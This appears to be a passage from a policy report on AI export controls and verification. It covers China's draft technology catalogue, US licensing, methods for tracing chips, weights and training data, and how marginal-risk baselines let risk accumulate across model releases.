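Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explains that these criteria are alternatives. Some press accounts combined them differently. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes a restriction on models trained on "important data" that also have either two trillion parameters or a top-ten rank. The annex to the announcement lists important data as a separate ground for control, so a two-trillion-parameter model would need a licence even if its developer had trained it entirely on public web pages.

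The computing threshold would not have covered any Chinese model that was public on 20 October. ChinaTalk cites Epoch AI's estimate that the largest training runs for these models took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold. Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Qwen 3.8 each had more than two trillion parameters.

The two measures come apart because of a design called a mixture of experts, in which a model uses only a small part of its network for each word. A standard estimate of training compute is six operations for each parameter in use, for each token of training text. One of the Qwen models has 2.4 trillion parameters, and its name indicates that about 95 billion of them are in use at a time. To reach 10²⁶ operations, its developer would have to train it on

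10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 95 billion) ≈ 175 trillion tokens.

If the model used all its parameters for every token, about 7 trillion would be enough. A rule that counted only operations would therefore miss very large models from companies that are short of chips, as most Chinese developers are. But ChinaTalk points out that developers could design models to stay just below two trillion parameters. This would limit performance if larger models work better. Alibaba announced in September that it planned models of five to ten trillion parameters.

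The top-ten test is the vaguest. It refers to public rankings from mainstream testing organisations and large platforms, based on overall performance, specialised abilities, number of calls, safety, training efficiency or other measures. The annex does not name any ranking body, and rankings often disagree. A model could need a licence in March but not in April because it had dropped to eleventh place, even though its weights had not changed.

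### Data, clusters and dangerous uses

The draft's rules also depend on a model's training data. It would ban the export of large models that are offered as services and were trained on China's "core data", the most sensitive class in Chinese data law. Models trained on "important data" would need a licence. China's internet regulator defines important data broadly, as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety.

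This is an unusual way to control training data, because the restriction also covers weights trained on that data. A company could keep every training file in Beijing and still need permission to send the model abroad. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) explains that China's rules on sending data abroad would apply separately, so a company might have to comply with both sets of rules.

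Two exceptions apply to important data. The first covers data that anyone can lawfully obtain. The second applies if important data made up no more than 0.1% of the data the company used, and the company shows that this important data did not materially improve the model's ability to develop core technology in the relevant field, that the company took the necessary security measures, and that the model does not reproduce the data in its answers.

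The percentage alone would be a weak safeguard. If the ministry measured it in tokens, a model trained on 15 trillion tokens could include 15 billion tokens of important data. The threat-related text that O'Brien and colleagues used to attack their filtered models would be 0.002% of that total. The condition about the model's abilities matters more, and a company could hardly meet it without testing the model.

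For computing power, the draft controls know-how. Exporters would need a licence for certain technologies used to connect, schedule and repair clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips. The list also includes some chip and memory designs, but Akin notes the ministry's assurance that products made with listed technologies are not themselves controlled. The entry on clusters therefore doesn't restrict a foreign company that wants to rent a Chinese data centre.

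Other entries in the draft depend on how the AI would be used. The draft would ban the export of AI that generates malicious code and adapts it to avoid detection, if the AI meets certain thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. It would also ban the export of high-performance agents for use in such settings. AI that helps people find software vulnerabilities would need an export licence if it scored well enough on specified benchmarks. Both defenders and attackers want that ability, which may be why the ministries proposed a licence rather than a ban.

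### How the model reaches the customer

China's Ministry of Commerce told reporters that it would judge different ways of selling a model abroad by whether restricted technology moves out of China. IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reproduces the ministry's answers.

Letting a foreigner use a restricted model through an app, a website or a programming interface does not count as exporting the model's technology. The ministry also excludes lightweight versions that run on a customer's own device, such as a phone, but it has not defined "lightweight" precisely. Jincheng Tongda & Neal advise companies not to rely on the label. A provider that sent technical documents or model files along with its online service could still be exporting them.

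Putting the weights on a server abroad meets the test, even if the Chinese company keeps the intellectual property or complete control of the server. But the company may qualify for an automatic licence if the server belongs to its own overseas cloud or the risk is similarly controllable. The ministry says this procedure is almost immediate once a company has filed.

The AI controls also favour open release. They don't cover technology that is already public through open release or academic papers. Publishing a restricted model for the first time would count as an export, but it would qualify for an automatic licence. The ministry says it wants to support open development, which has greatly benefited Chinese companies. In mid-2026, their models accounted for about 61% of the text that passed through OpenRouter, a large American service for switching between models.

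The ministry's answers about hosted access and automatic licences cover restricted models, but not models in the banned class, such as those trained on core data. A company with a banned-class model may not be allowed to offer foreigners online access to it, let alone publish it.

### Registration has already begun

The comment period closed on 15 November, and the latest report, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), still treated the list as a draft on 3 December.

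One part took effect at once. Since 16 October, anyone exporting a technology on the draft list has had to register with the Commerce Ministry first, and this will continue until the revised catalogue takes effect. It applies even to exports that were already under way. According to 經濟通's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026), companies have to register when they:

- transfer ownership of the technology abroad;
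- license technology in China for use abroad;
- come under the ownership or actual control of a foreign party;
- export in any other way that the ministry specifies.

The third of these would cover a sale of the company, even if the weights stay in China. ChinaTalk connects it to Manus, a Chinese maker of AI agents that had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025, but the deal was undone after a Chinese security review. Under the new system, officials could treat such a sale as an export of technology, so they would not need to rely on their powers over investment.

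Companies must give details of the recipient, the destination, the technology, its purpose and the expected value of the deal. An assessor of a transfer would want this information, and the EU's incident reports would not provide it for an authorised sale. But companies decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list, and Akin warns that it is still unclear which activities they must register. For example, a developer that copies weights to its own server in Frankfurt has not sold them or licensed them to an outsider, so it may be unclear whether it has to do anything yet.

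A social media account run by China's state broadcaster reported on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then gone ahead with open releases and overseas licensing, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. That took less than a week, which suggests that the ministry was recording these transfers more than examining them, though a state outlet had reason to choose examples that went smoothly.

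### One model, four ways of moving it

Suppose a developer in California and another in Hangzhou have built the same model, which has 2.5 trillion parameters and took 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations to train. Neither developer used important data, and no one has published the weights. Each developer wants to reach users in Germany.

The limits on the American developer depend on whether the Commerce Department has sent it a letter. Without one, the main limits are embargoes on certain countries, lists of forbidden recipients and rules against certain uses, none of which would normally stop a sale to an ordinary company in Munich. The table's third column assumes the developer has received a letter like the one Anthropic received, and the fourth assumes that China adopts its draft unchanged.

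| Movement | United States, no letter | United States, with a letter | China, under the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access for German users | No licence | Licence | No licence |
| A copy on a Munich customer's server | Usually no licence | Licence | Licence |
| A copy on the developer's own server in Frankfurt | Usually no licence | Probably a licence | Licence, probably automatic |
| Open release | No licence | Unclear | Automatic licence; no controls once public |

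The third column includes "probably" because the June letter concerned foreign persons. A developer could argue that it may move weights to Frankfurt if only Americans can access them, but it would be hard to run a German data centre that way. The legal status of open release is unclear because American controls generally do not apply to published technology, yet publishing weights would make them available to any foreigner with an internet connection. A developer that published weights in defiance of a letter would risk breaking the law.

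China's draft handles the middle two cases more sensibly than American law, which treats them alike when there is no letter. A developer keeps its controls over a copy on its own server in Frankfurt but may lose them over a customer's copy, so the draft requires the fuller review only for the customer's copy.

Open release is an exception to this pattern, because the draft would give it the easiest licence even though it removes more control than any other authorised transfer. If the ministry hesitated over the Munich customer, the Hangzhou developer could publish the weights under an automatic licence and let the customer download them. Most companies wouldn't do this for one customer, since they would lose the fee and share their work with every competitor. But companies that intend to publish anyway would face less scrutiny than those that want to give a single copy to a customer they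 have vetted.

Open models help researchers and companies that could never train their own, and a government can reasonably decide that these benefits justify the risk of leniency. But that is a judgement about benefits, and an automatic licence leaves little time to check whether a particular model is an exception.

### Where controls on open models can still work

Export licensing cannot recall a model's weights once they have been published. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control at that point but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Those chokepoints would have to be things that users of the weights still need and that a government can withhold.

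Chips are an obvious candidate, and a rough calculation shows how much they could help. A model with two trillion parameters takes up about 2,000 gigabytes if each parameter is stored in one byte, or 1,000 gigabytes if a user compresses it to half a byte. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory. Before allowing for working memory, the larger version would need at least 15 of these chips and the smaller version at least 8, which fit in one ordinary AI server.

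Chip controls are thus unlikely to stop a determined group from running a single copy of a model. They could do more to stop the group from running thousands of copies at once or retraining the model extensively, because both take far more hardware. But the Blackwell rack in Shanghai and the loose rules on renting suggest that smuggling and rented computing weaken the controls even against these larger uses.

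Companies that host open models are another possible chokepoint. Many users would rather pay these companies than buy servers, and the companies can watch for misuse and close accounts, much as the original developer could have. The people most worth stopping are also the most likely to run the model privately, although the cost of hardware would deter some.

The best time for a government to act is before publication, when only the developer has the weights. The US government can't license a release by Moonshot in Beijing, but China's government could, and its draft gives it notice of the release through the licensing system. According to ChinaTalk, companies have an incentive to publish large models before the catalogue becomes final, because models that are already public will fall outside it.

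### Does either government use safety evaluations?

Export officials in both countries rely mainly on indirect signs of danger. The Diffusion Rule based its controls on the size of the training run, the recipient's country and headquarters, and the security of data centres. The June letter named two models and restricted them by the user's nationality. China's draft bases its controls on size, rank, training data, purpose and how the model reaches the customer.

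Safety evidence apparently played some part in the American case, if a reported jailbreak prompted the letter. But the department published no test that Anthropic's models had failed, and no standard that they had met when it lifted the order. The executive order of 2 June, issued only ten days before the letter, included a voluntary cyber review, so the government was at least preparing a way to produce better evidence.

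China's draft makes more use of test results than the American controls do. Its benchmarks for AI that finds software vulnerabilities measure roughly what a safety evaluator would, and a high score leads to stricter control. Safety is also one of the rankings that can count in the draft's top-ten test so, oddly, a model could need an export licence because it was among the ten safest in the world.

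That makes sense if the purpose is to keep valuable technology at home. ChinaTalk classes the controls on frontier models, chip designs and clusters as mainly protecting intellectual property, and those on training data and cyber capabilities as mainly protecting the state. The Chinese government regards the two aims as connected, and the ministry stresses misuse and human control in its explanation. But an outsider can learn little about how dangerous a model is from a licence requirement with several purposes, since officials might hold back a harmless model because it is commercially valuable.

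A small model can also be more dangerous than its size suggests. A developer could train a model of seven billion parameters specifically to help with virology, and it would fall far below 10²⁶ operations and two trillion parameters. China's export controls might still cover it if it placed in the top ten of a public ranking of virology skills. Without such a ranking, officials would have no reason to stop its export until someone tested it.

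## Can an evaluator find out where weights, data and computing power are?

An export official can refuse a licence only for a transfer that someone reports or discovers, and a developer's list of sites is of limited use to an assessor who can't check it. Chips are easier to trace than weights or data, because they are physical objects that use a lot of electricity and come from a few factories, whereas copying a file leaves no mark on the original.

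The amount of proof an evaluator needs depends on who might be lying. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider a government that would spend billions of dollars to hide a treaty violation. They conclude that most technical methods need years of work before they could withstand such an opponent, although letting inspectors into data centres can often make up for missing technology. Expert estimates of what it would take to develop verification hardware that rival states could rely on range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists. An evaluator who only wants to confirm that a fairly honest company has kept its list of sites up to date needs much less proof.

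### Locating a chip by timing its reply

One way to locate a chip is to measure how long it takes to answer a message. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes the basic procedure:

1. A server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge over the internet, such as a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that no other chip has, and sends it back.
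3. The server checks the signature and notes how long the reply took.
4. Other landmarks do the same, and the chip must be somewhere that fits all the measurements.

Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in glass fibre, and a signal has to go there and back, so

maximum distance ≈ ½ × reply time × 200 kilometres per millisecond.

Suppose a landmark in Singapore had been checking the rack of Blackwell chips that went to Malaysia and later turned up in Shanghai. A reply within four milliseconds would have placed the rack no more than 400 kilometres away. A reply from Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, would have taken at least 38 milliseconds.

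A fast reply is much stronger evidence of a chip's location than a slow one. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that whoever runs the machine can delay a reply but can't make the signal travel faster. A slow reply could mean that the rack is in Shanghai or that the network is busy, so landmarks need to be near where the chips are supposed to be. If a chip stops replying, investigators have a reason to visit but don't learn where the chip is.

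Hoefer (2025) objects in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* that people can easily route location signals through other networks. This is a serious problem for methods that rely on internet addresses. In October 2026 the security company Lava found 32 of Nvidia's B300 chips at Chinese addresses, but warned that the chips might be elsewhere (The Vanguard USA, *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs*). The timing of a chip's reply is harder to fake, because a detour makes the reply slower. To make a distant chip look close, someone would need a nearby machine that could answer in its place.

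That makes the secret key the weak point. Scher and Thiergart doubted in 2024 that existing chips could protect their keys from a capable state. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates* tests an alternative that identifies a chip by small timing differences between its processing units. It therefore works on chips without the newest security features. The method located a B200 chip to within 79 kilometres and an older V100 to within 298 kilometres, though the V100's nearest usable landmark was further away.

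This is accurate enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not always to tell neighbouring countries apart. Johor is across a narrow strait from Singapore, so a 79-kilometre radius around a data centre in Johor could include Singapore too. An assessor who needs to know which government could demand access would have to look at property records or visit the site.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites an estimate that a network of several dozen landmarks would cost less than $1 million over several years. Manufacturers could add the function to chips through a firmware update, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026).

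### Inspecting the site

Inspectors can also visit a data centre, count the chips and compare their serial numbers with a register. They can check a random sample instead of every chip. If 200 of a site's 10,000 chips were missing, an inspector who looked for 150 chosen at random from the register would have about a 95% chance of discovering that at least one was missing. Cameras and checks at the exits could show whether anyone removed chips between visits.

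Surprise matters in an inspection because an operator with enough warning could rearrange the evidence. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticises a proposed American law for mentioning only "periodic" audits. She says she has no legal background, but her comparison with nuclear inspections, which can be random or at short notice, is fair.

Researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington assessed whether inspections, timed replies and other methods, including GPS, video calls and inventory software, were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, told Tavenner that only physical inspections and timed replies met all four criteria. The team also simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than timed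 replies in any of them. Feldgoise still recommends inspections as a supplement, particularly for following up a suspicious result.

### What chip makers and legislators have done

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require location or inventory checks on advanced chips sent abroad. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could meet them. *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (Newsroom America, 2026) notes that the staff never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

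Nvidia already had much of the technology. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, optional software that customers could use to monitor their chips. To locate a chip, the software uses the chip's security functions and the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require some foreign cloud companies to use the software so that the Commerce Department could audit where their chips are. It also promised to check customers' sites after delivery.

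The Fleet Intelligence tracking software covers more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. By comparison, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had taken the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 chips to China by the end of 2025. The people who hold those chips are the least likely to install the software. It can therefore help an evaluator check sites a company has declared, but it is unlikely to find chips that have already disappeared.

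The Chip Security Act was close to passing in early December. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that on 3 December the last senator whose approval it needed agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed. Under the text that a House committee approved in March, the Commerce Department would have up to a year to impose the requirement. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) lists ways to comply, including timed signals, inspections and companies' sworn statements. A sworn statement gives an assessor little more than the developer's own list would, though lying in one carries a legal risk. The act would not let anyone switch off a diverted chip.

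### Who is using the chip?

Even knowing a chip's exact location doesn't tell an evaluator who is using it. Hoefer gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which could be running services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The UN Scientific Advisory Board also warns that developers can get around location checks by renting data centres in other countries. The checks would not detect this, because every chip would still be at its registered location.

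IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* treats a chip's location, user and use as separate things to verify. To identify the user, an assessor needs the cloud company's customer records. Those records became more important in November 2026, when the Commerce Department issued a rule that Eastland describes as a first step towards blocking Chinese companies from renting clusters that could train advanced models.

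### Satellites and electricity

Very large data centres are hard to hide. Satellites can photograph them and their power lines during construction, and the electricity supply gives a rough idea of how many chips a site could run. An H100-generation chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. A site with 50,000 of them would need about 70 megawatts, enough for tens of thousands of homes.

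Scher and Thiergart think a search for undeclared sites might work above roughly that size. They prefer to track chips from the factory onward, because satellite images are unlikely to distinguish an AI data centre from other data centres, or sometimes even from other industrial buildings. A site with 5,000 chips would need only about 7 megawatts, and the rack in Shanghai would need little more than a tenth of a megawatt. So satellites could help find a secret training campus, but would not show that a customer in Munich had installed one server and copied a model onto it.

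### Weights: checking the copies that are known

An evaluator tracing weights has to start with the developer's records. Access logs record which account opened or copied a file, when, and from which machine. The evaluator can compare them with the developer's register of storage locations and ask about any copy stored elsewhere. But logs cover only the systems that keep them, and the evaluator has to trust that no one has edited the logs.

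A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that a computer calculates from an entire file. Changing a single weight produces a completely different code. If the hash of a model in Frankfurt matches that of the model an evaluator tested in Virginia, the weights are the same. But a search for matching hashes could miss dangerous copies, because compressing a model or training it a little further changes its hash.

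The evaluator also needs to know that the server in Frankfurt is running the file that someone hashed. Confidential computing can provide evidence of this. The chip runs the model in a protected area that the machine's operator can't see into, and produces a signed statement of what it has loaded. Scher and Thiergart suggest using this to confirm that a company deploys the same model that evaluators tested. Confidential computing could also keep the weights secret from the evaluator and the test questions secret from the developer. However, the UN Scientific Advisory Board says it is unlikely to withstand every attack by a state.

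Companies have been slow to offer protected computing to users of frontier models. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 20 ways to govern AI models in use, based on documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. Nvidia sells chips that support protected computing, and Google and Amazon offer it elsewhere in their clouds, but none of the four companies offered it through the interface that customers use to query the models. Ansari thinks they could offer it there within two or three years and attributes the delay to product decisions, not missing technology.

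Limits on a data centre's outgoing traffic make weights harder to remove. A two-trillion-parameter model that takes up 2,000 gigabytes could be sent out in about 27 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. With a cap of one megabyte per second, the transfer would take 23 days, which gives the staff more time to notice. At about four bytes per token, the cap would still allow 250,000 tokens of text per second, enough for 5,000 users at 50 tokens each. The cap would be far too low for a popular video service, and it wouldn't stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building.

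### Why no one can rule out another copy

These methods can show that a known copy is where it should be, but they can't show that no other copy exists. An inspector can compare the number of chips a factory made with the number at declared sites, and a chip moved from Malaysia to Shanghai will be missing from the Malaysian site. There is no equivalent total for weights, and after a theft the original file still works and has the same hash.

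The closest thing to proof would be a developer's record showing that, since the start of training, the weights had been unencrypted only inside protected hardware and that only listed machines had received the keys. A stray copy would then be useless. This would still depend on the hardware having no serious flaw, and a developer couldn't create such a record for a model that had already been on ordinary servers.

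An evaluator could also look for the chips that a hidden copy would need. Scher and Thiergart argue that governments could be confident that no one was secretly developing dangerous AI if they accounted for nearly all AI chips and verified how they were used. That standard is demanding for detecting a single copy, because hundreds of thousands of chips are probably already missing and a copy may need only one server. Interviews and protection for whistleblowers may be more useful, since at least one person usually knows about an unauthorised copy.

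Outsiders can examine a model's published weights for evidence of where they came from. The American researcher Will Depue found that the random values with which developers start training can leave traces in the finished weights, and that these traces differ between types of chip. His results matched the declared hardware for all 24 models he used as a check, according to Fakti.bg's *AI's "DNA" reveals China's secrets*. He also found traces of Blackwell chips in six models from four Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot. The traces do not show where the chips were, and the companies could have used rented chips abroad. They also identify only the type of chip that generated the starting values, and a different machine may have done the rest of the training.

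### Keeping a model's use in one country

Providers already let some customers choose where a hosted model processes their requests. When Ansari collected his evidence in May 2026, Anthropic's customers could choose between the United States and worldwide processing, Google offered a range of regions, and OpenAI let eligible customers set a region for each project. Ansari rates restricting processing to a chosen region as deployable now.

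An evaluator could check the settings and read the logs. Ansari warns that the logs show where a request entered the system and where the provider routed it, but don't prove which hardware produced the answer. A timed check on a chip could prove this if the chip had also attested to the model it was running, but customers can't yet get one from any of the four companies.

Restricting where a model is used also doesn't restrict where its weights are stored. A provider could process every German customer's requests in Germany and keep a backup copy of the weights in Singapore. And the restriction works only if the provider cooperates. Ansari found none of his 20 mechanisms adequate against a well-resourced state that runs the model itself.

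### Training data

Data is the hardest of the three to trace, because much of a frontier model's training material is public and many legitimate copies exist. For a private dataset, a developer can keep a record of where the material came from, who handled it, what they changed and who received it. If the dataset is sent from Berlin to Texas, comparing hashes from each end can show whether the files were changed on the way, but not whether someone in Berlin also sent them to anyone else.

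It is harder to prove that a developer trained a model on the data it declared. One approach is for the developer to save copies of the model during training and record the data used between them. A verifier picks stretches of the training at random, repeats them with the declared data and checks whether the results match the next saved copy. Scher and Thiergart discuss this method mainly as a way to check what chips have been used for. The re-running would need a data centre that both sides trust, because the verifier's machines would handle the developer's code and weights.

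Repeating even a small sample of a frontier training run takes a lot of computing power. For a run of 10²⁶ operations, repeating 1% takes 10²⁴ operations. If each chip does 400 trillion useful operations per second, 1,000 chips would need about 29 days.

A verifier that repeats only a small sample of the training can also miss small false declarations. Suppose it divides the training into 1,000 stretches and repeats ten of them. If the developer misdeclared the data for 30% of the stretches, the verifier would have a 97% chance of catching at least one. If the developer misdeclared 1%, the verifier would miss it about 90% of the time. Dangerous material can take up much less than 1% of a training set, so re-running is better for confirming what data a developer mostly used than for proving that the developer left out a few virology papers.

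Mathematical proofs could in principle replace re-running the computation and keep the data secret. But Ansari reports that proving how a frontier model produced even one answer is orders of magnitude too expensive for commercial use, and a whole training run involves vastly more computation. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists the origin of training data among what can be verified now or soon. That is reasonable if it means checking well-kept records, but optimistic if it means proving that a frontier model was trained on no other data.

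### Training in many places at once

Legal thresholds count training wherever it happens, but verifiers may not see all of it if developers split the work between sites. A site with 5,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations per second, would take about 19 months to reach 10²⁶ operations. Twenty such sites could reach it in 29 days if they lost no time communicating. If each site were in a different country, no government would see more than a twentieth of the work. In practice, communication over long distances slows training, but Scher and Thiergart expect better methods to make this less of an obstacle.

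Data centres could account for how they use their chips, and verifiers could check a sample of the records. Suppose a site runs 10,000 chips for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours, and verifiers confirm what the chips did for 95% of that time. The other 360,000 chip-hours would be enough for about 5 × 10²³ operations, or half a percent of a training run of 10²⁶ operations. But the unexplained time at 200 such sites would be enough for the whole run.

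Scher and Thiergart also propose limiting the connections between chips. Chips could be placed in groups of 128, for example, with fast connections inside each group and slow connections to the outside. Each group could still run models that answer questions in text, but the groups couldn't share updates fast enough to train a large model together efficiently. Inspectors could check the network equipment without seeing any code. The limits would hinder legitimate work with images and video, and they might fail if developers found ways to train with less communication.

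An evaluator with complete records from every site would still have to decide which work to count. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, give the example of DeepSeek-V3, for which DeepSeek reported direct development costs of less than $6 million. That figure left out the cost of R1, a stronger model whose abilities DeepSeek had distilled into V3. Casper and colleagues would also count the computing used to create data and to train versions that the developer later discards, while the Frontier Model Forum's guidelines would exclude discarded versions.

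The choice of which computing to count can decide whether a model crosses a threshold. Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10²⁵ operations for the final training run, 3 × 10²⁵ for a teacher model and 2 × 10²⁵ for discarded versions. The final run alone is below 10²⁶, but the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶. If a partner company abroad had trained the teacher, an evaluator might not know to ask about it. Casper and colleagues would treat formal partners as one developer and require an itemised report that others could audit. They would generally leave out the computing behind models that anyone can download, since the developer didn't pay for it and outsiders often can't find out how much was used.

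The table summarises what an evaluator can check. The first column of findings covers checks that don't need the model developer's help, though some need help from chip makers or data centre operators.

| Asset | Can be verified now | Needs the developer's cooperation | Cannot be verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | That a very large site exists; the approximate location of chips that answer timed checks; the number of chips at a site open to inspectors | What the developer used the chips for; the total computing behind a model, including teacher models and discarded versions | The location of every smuggled chip; that many small sites have not trained a model together in secret |
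| Weights | Whether two published copies are identical; in some cases, the type of chip that generated the starting values | Where known copies are, who has opened them and whether they match the tested model | That no other copy exists |
| Training data | Whether a file matches a published hash | Where the data came from, who received it and whether sampled parts of the training used it | That no one else has a copy; that a frontier model's training left out a small set of dangerous material |

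## How should risks that add up across releases, developers and countries be assessed?

An evaluator who could locate every copy of a model would still have to work out how much danger the copies pose together. Most assessments estimate only how much more dangerous the world would be if one developer released one model. That increase is the model's marginal risk, and it depends on what the assessor compares the model with.

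### Choosing a baseline

An assessor can compare a new model with a world without AI, with the tools people have today, with the developer's last model or with competitors' models.

| Baseline | What the comparison shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, or the AI of a past year | How much risk AI has added in all | Hard to estimate once AI is in use everywhere |
| Today's tools, including AI | What this release adds | Rises as the tools become more dangerous |
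| The developer's last model | What has changed since the last assessment | Assumes that the last model was acceptable |
| Competitors' models | Whether people could get the same help elsewhere | The developer has to judge models it can't inspect |

The first comparison takes the most work. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends using historical frequencies, past cases and expert judgement to estimate how each part of an attack would go without language models, and then estimating how much the models change it. This suits cyberattacks, which criminals carried out long before chatbots existed, better than loss of control over an AI system, which can't happen without AI.

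*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviews developers' safety policies and finds that developers do not consistently say which baseline they use. A "pre-AI" baseline might be the technology of 2023, while a "post-AI" one includes the most dangerous models already available. A company could truthfully report that the same model increases risk greatly against the first baseline and negligibly against the second.

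### The case for measuring only the increase

Criminals would attack hospitals' computers even without language models, so a developer can reasonably say that it should answer only for the attacks its model adds. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, agree that limits on dangers that existed before AI should usually apply to the increase in risk. They want developers to state that increase in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would kill far more people than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

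The increase in risk is also easier to estimate than the total risk. No one knows the yearly chance of an AI-assisted epidemic, but an experiment can show whether novices do better with a model than with a search engine. Measuring the increase also lets developers avoid pointless restrictions, such as making a model refuse to explain what textbooks already explain.

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) points out that European transport regulators use a related principle, under which a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. That principle allows no increase in risk, whereas an AI developer that accepts a "small" marginal risk allows an increase with every release.

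### How each release makes the next look acceptable

Once released, a model becomes one of the tools people already have. The next model can then pass if it is only slightly more dangerous than that one, and so on. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) call this a slippery slope in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* and warn that it could easily lead to exponential growth in risk. They are most concerned about open-weight models, which no one can withdraw. They still find it useful to assess marginal risk, the risk a model adds to that of existing tools, provided that developers also compare their models with ordinary tools such as internet searches.

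The problem gets worse when the baseline includes other companies. Koessler and colleagues warn that if developers included the models they expected competitors to release in the baseline, each might behave recklessly partly because it expected the others to. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares this to a laboratory with such poor security that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, a risk that would hardly become acceptable if other laboratories were just as careless.

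By October 2025, at least six companies had nonetheless written some version of this comparison into their safety frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. OpenAI's version allowed it to relax its safeguards if another developer released a model with dangerous capabilities and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to conclude that doing so wouldn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and it promised to stay more protective than the other developer. Meta counted a model as critical only if an attack would be impossible without that particular model. If Meta's test is taken literally, two companies that released equally dangerous models in the same week could each say its own wasn't critical.

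A company can use such a provision properly only if it knows that its competitor's model is as capable as its own and has weaker safeguards. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies have enough information to know this. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it was still working out whether the model had passed one of the company's own thresholds, and judging a competitor's model from outside is harder than judging one's own.

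Even a correct judgement wouldn't always keep the total risk constant. Harm from bad medical advice, for example, probably grows with the number of people who use a poorly safeguarded model, so a second such model increases the harm. Williams and colleagues also describe how standards could collapse suddenly if one careless company gave all the others a reason to relax their safeguards at the same time.

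Under Concordia AI and Z.AI's framework, how much scrutiny an open model needs depends on how it compares with the best closed models at the time. Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring for open models that surpass the best closed ones. They recommend standardised tests for open models level with the best closed ones, and only lighter measures for those well below.

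Comparing a model with the best closed models is a sensible way to ration evaluators' time, but the best closed models improve quickly. The same weights might need a full audit in January and only a light check by December, even though they could do just as much damage unless society's defences had improved. Because small increases in risk can compound, Tse and colleagues also want developers to review periodically whether the trend has changed what is safe to release, and to suspend the release of any model that crosses fixed red lines. These two provisions do more than the comparison with closed models to stop a dangerous frontier from becoming the standard for release.

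### Ten releases that all pass

An example with invented figures shows how far the total can rise. Suppose that the yearly risk of an AI-assisted catastrophe starts at 2%, and that a developer may release any model that adds less than 1 percentage point to the risk at the time. It releases ten models, and each adds 0.5 points. The first takes the risk from 2% to 2.5%, the second from 2.5% to 3%, and so on. All ten pass, and the yearly risk ends at

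2% + (10 × 0.5) = 7%.

The developer has followed the rule every time, and all its estimates were correct.

With a fixed baseline, the developer would instead have to count everything it had added since the start. The first model would still pass. The second would fail because it would bring the total added to 1 percentage point, and the total must stay below 1. The developer would have to stop at 2.5% or make the second model safer.

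If total risk were capped at 5%, the first six models would pass and the seventh would fail, because it would raise the total to 5.5%.

| Rule | Releases that pass | Yearly risk at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 point above the current risk | 10 | 7% |
| Less than 1 point added since the start | 1 | 2.5% |
| Total of no more than 5% | 6 | 5% |

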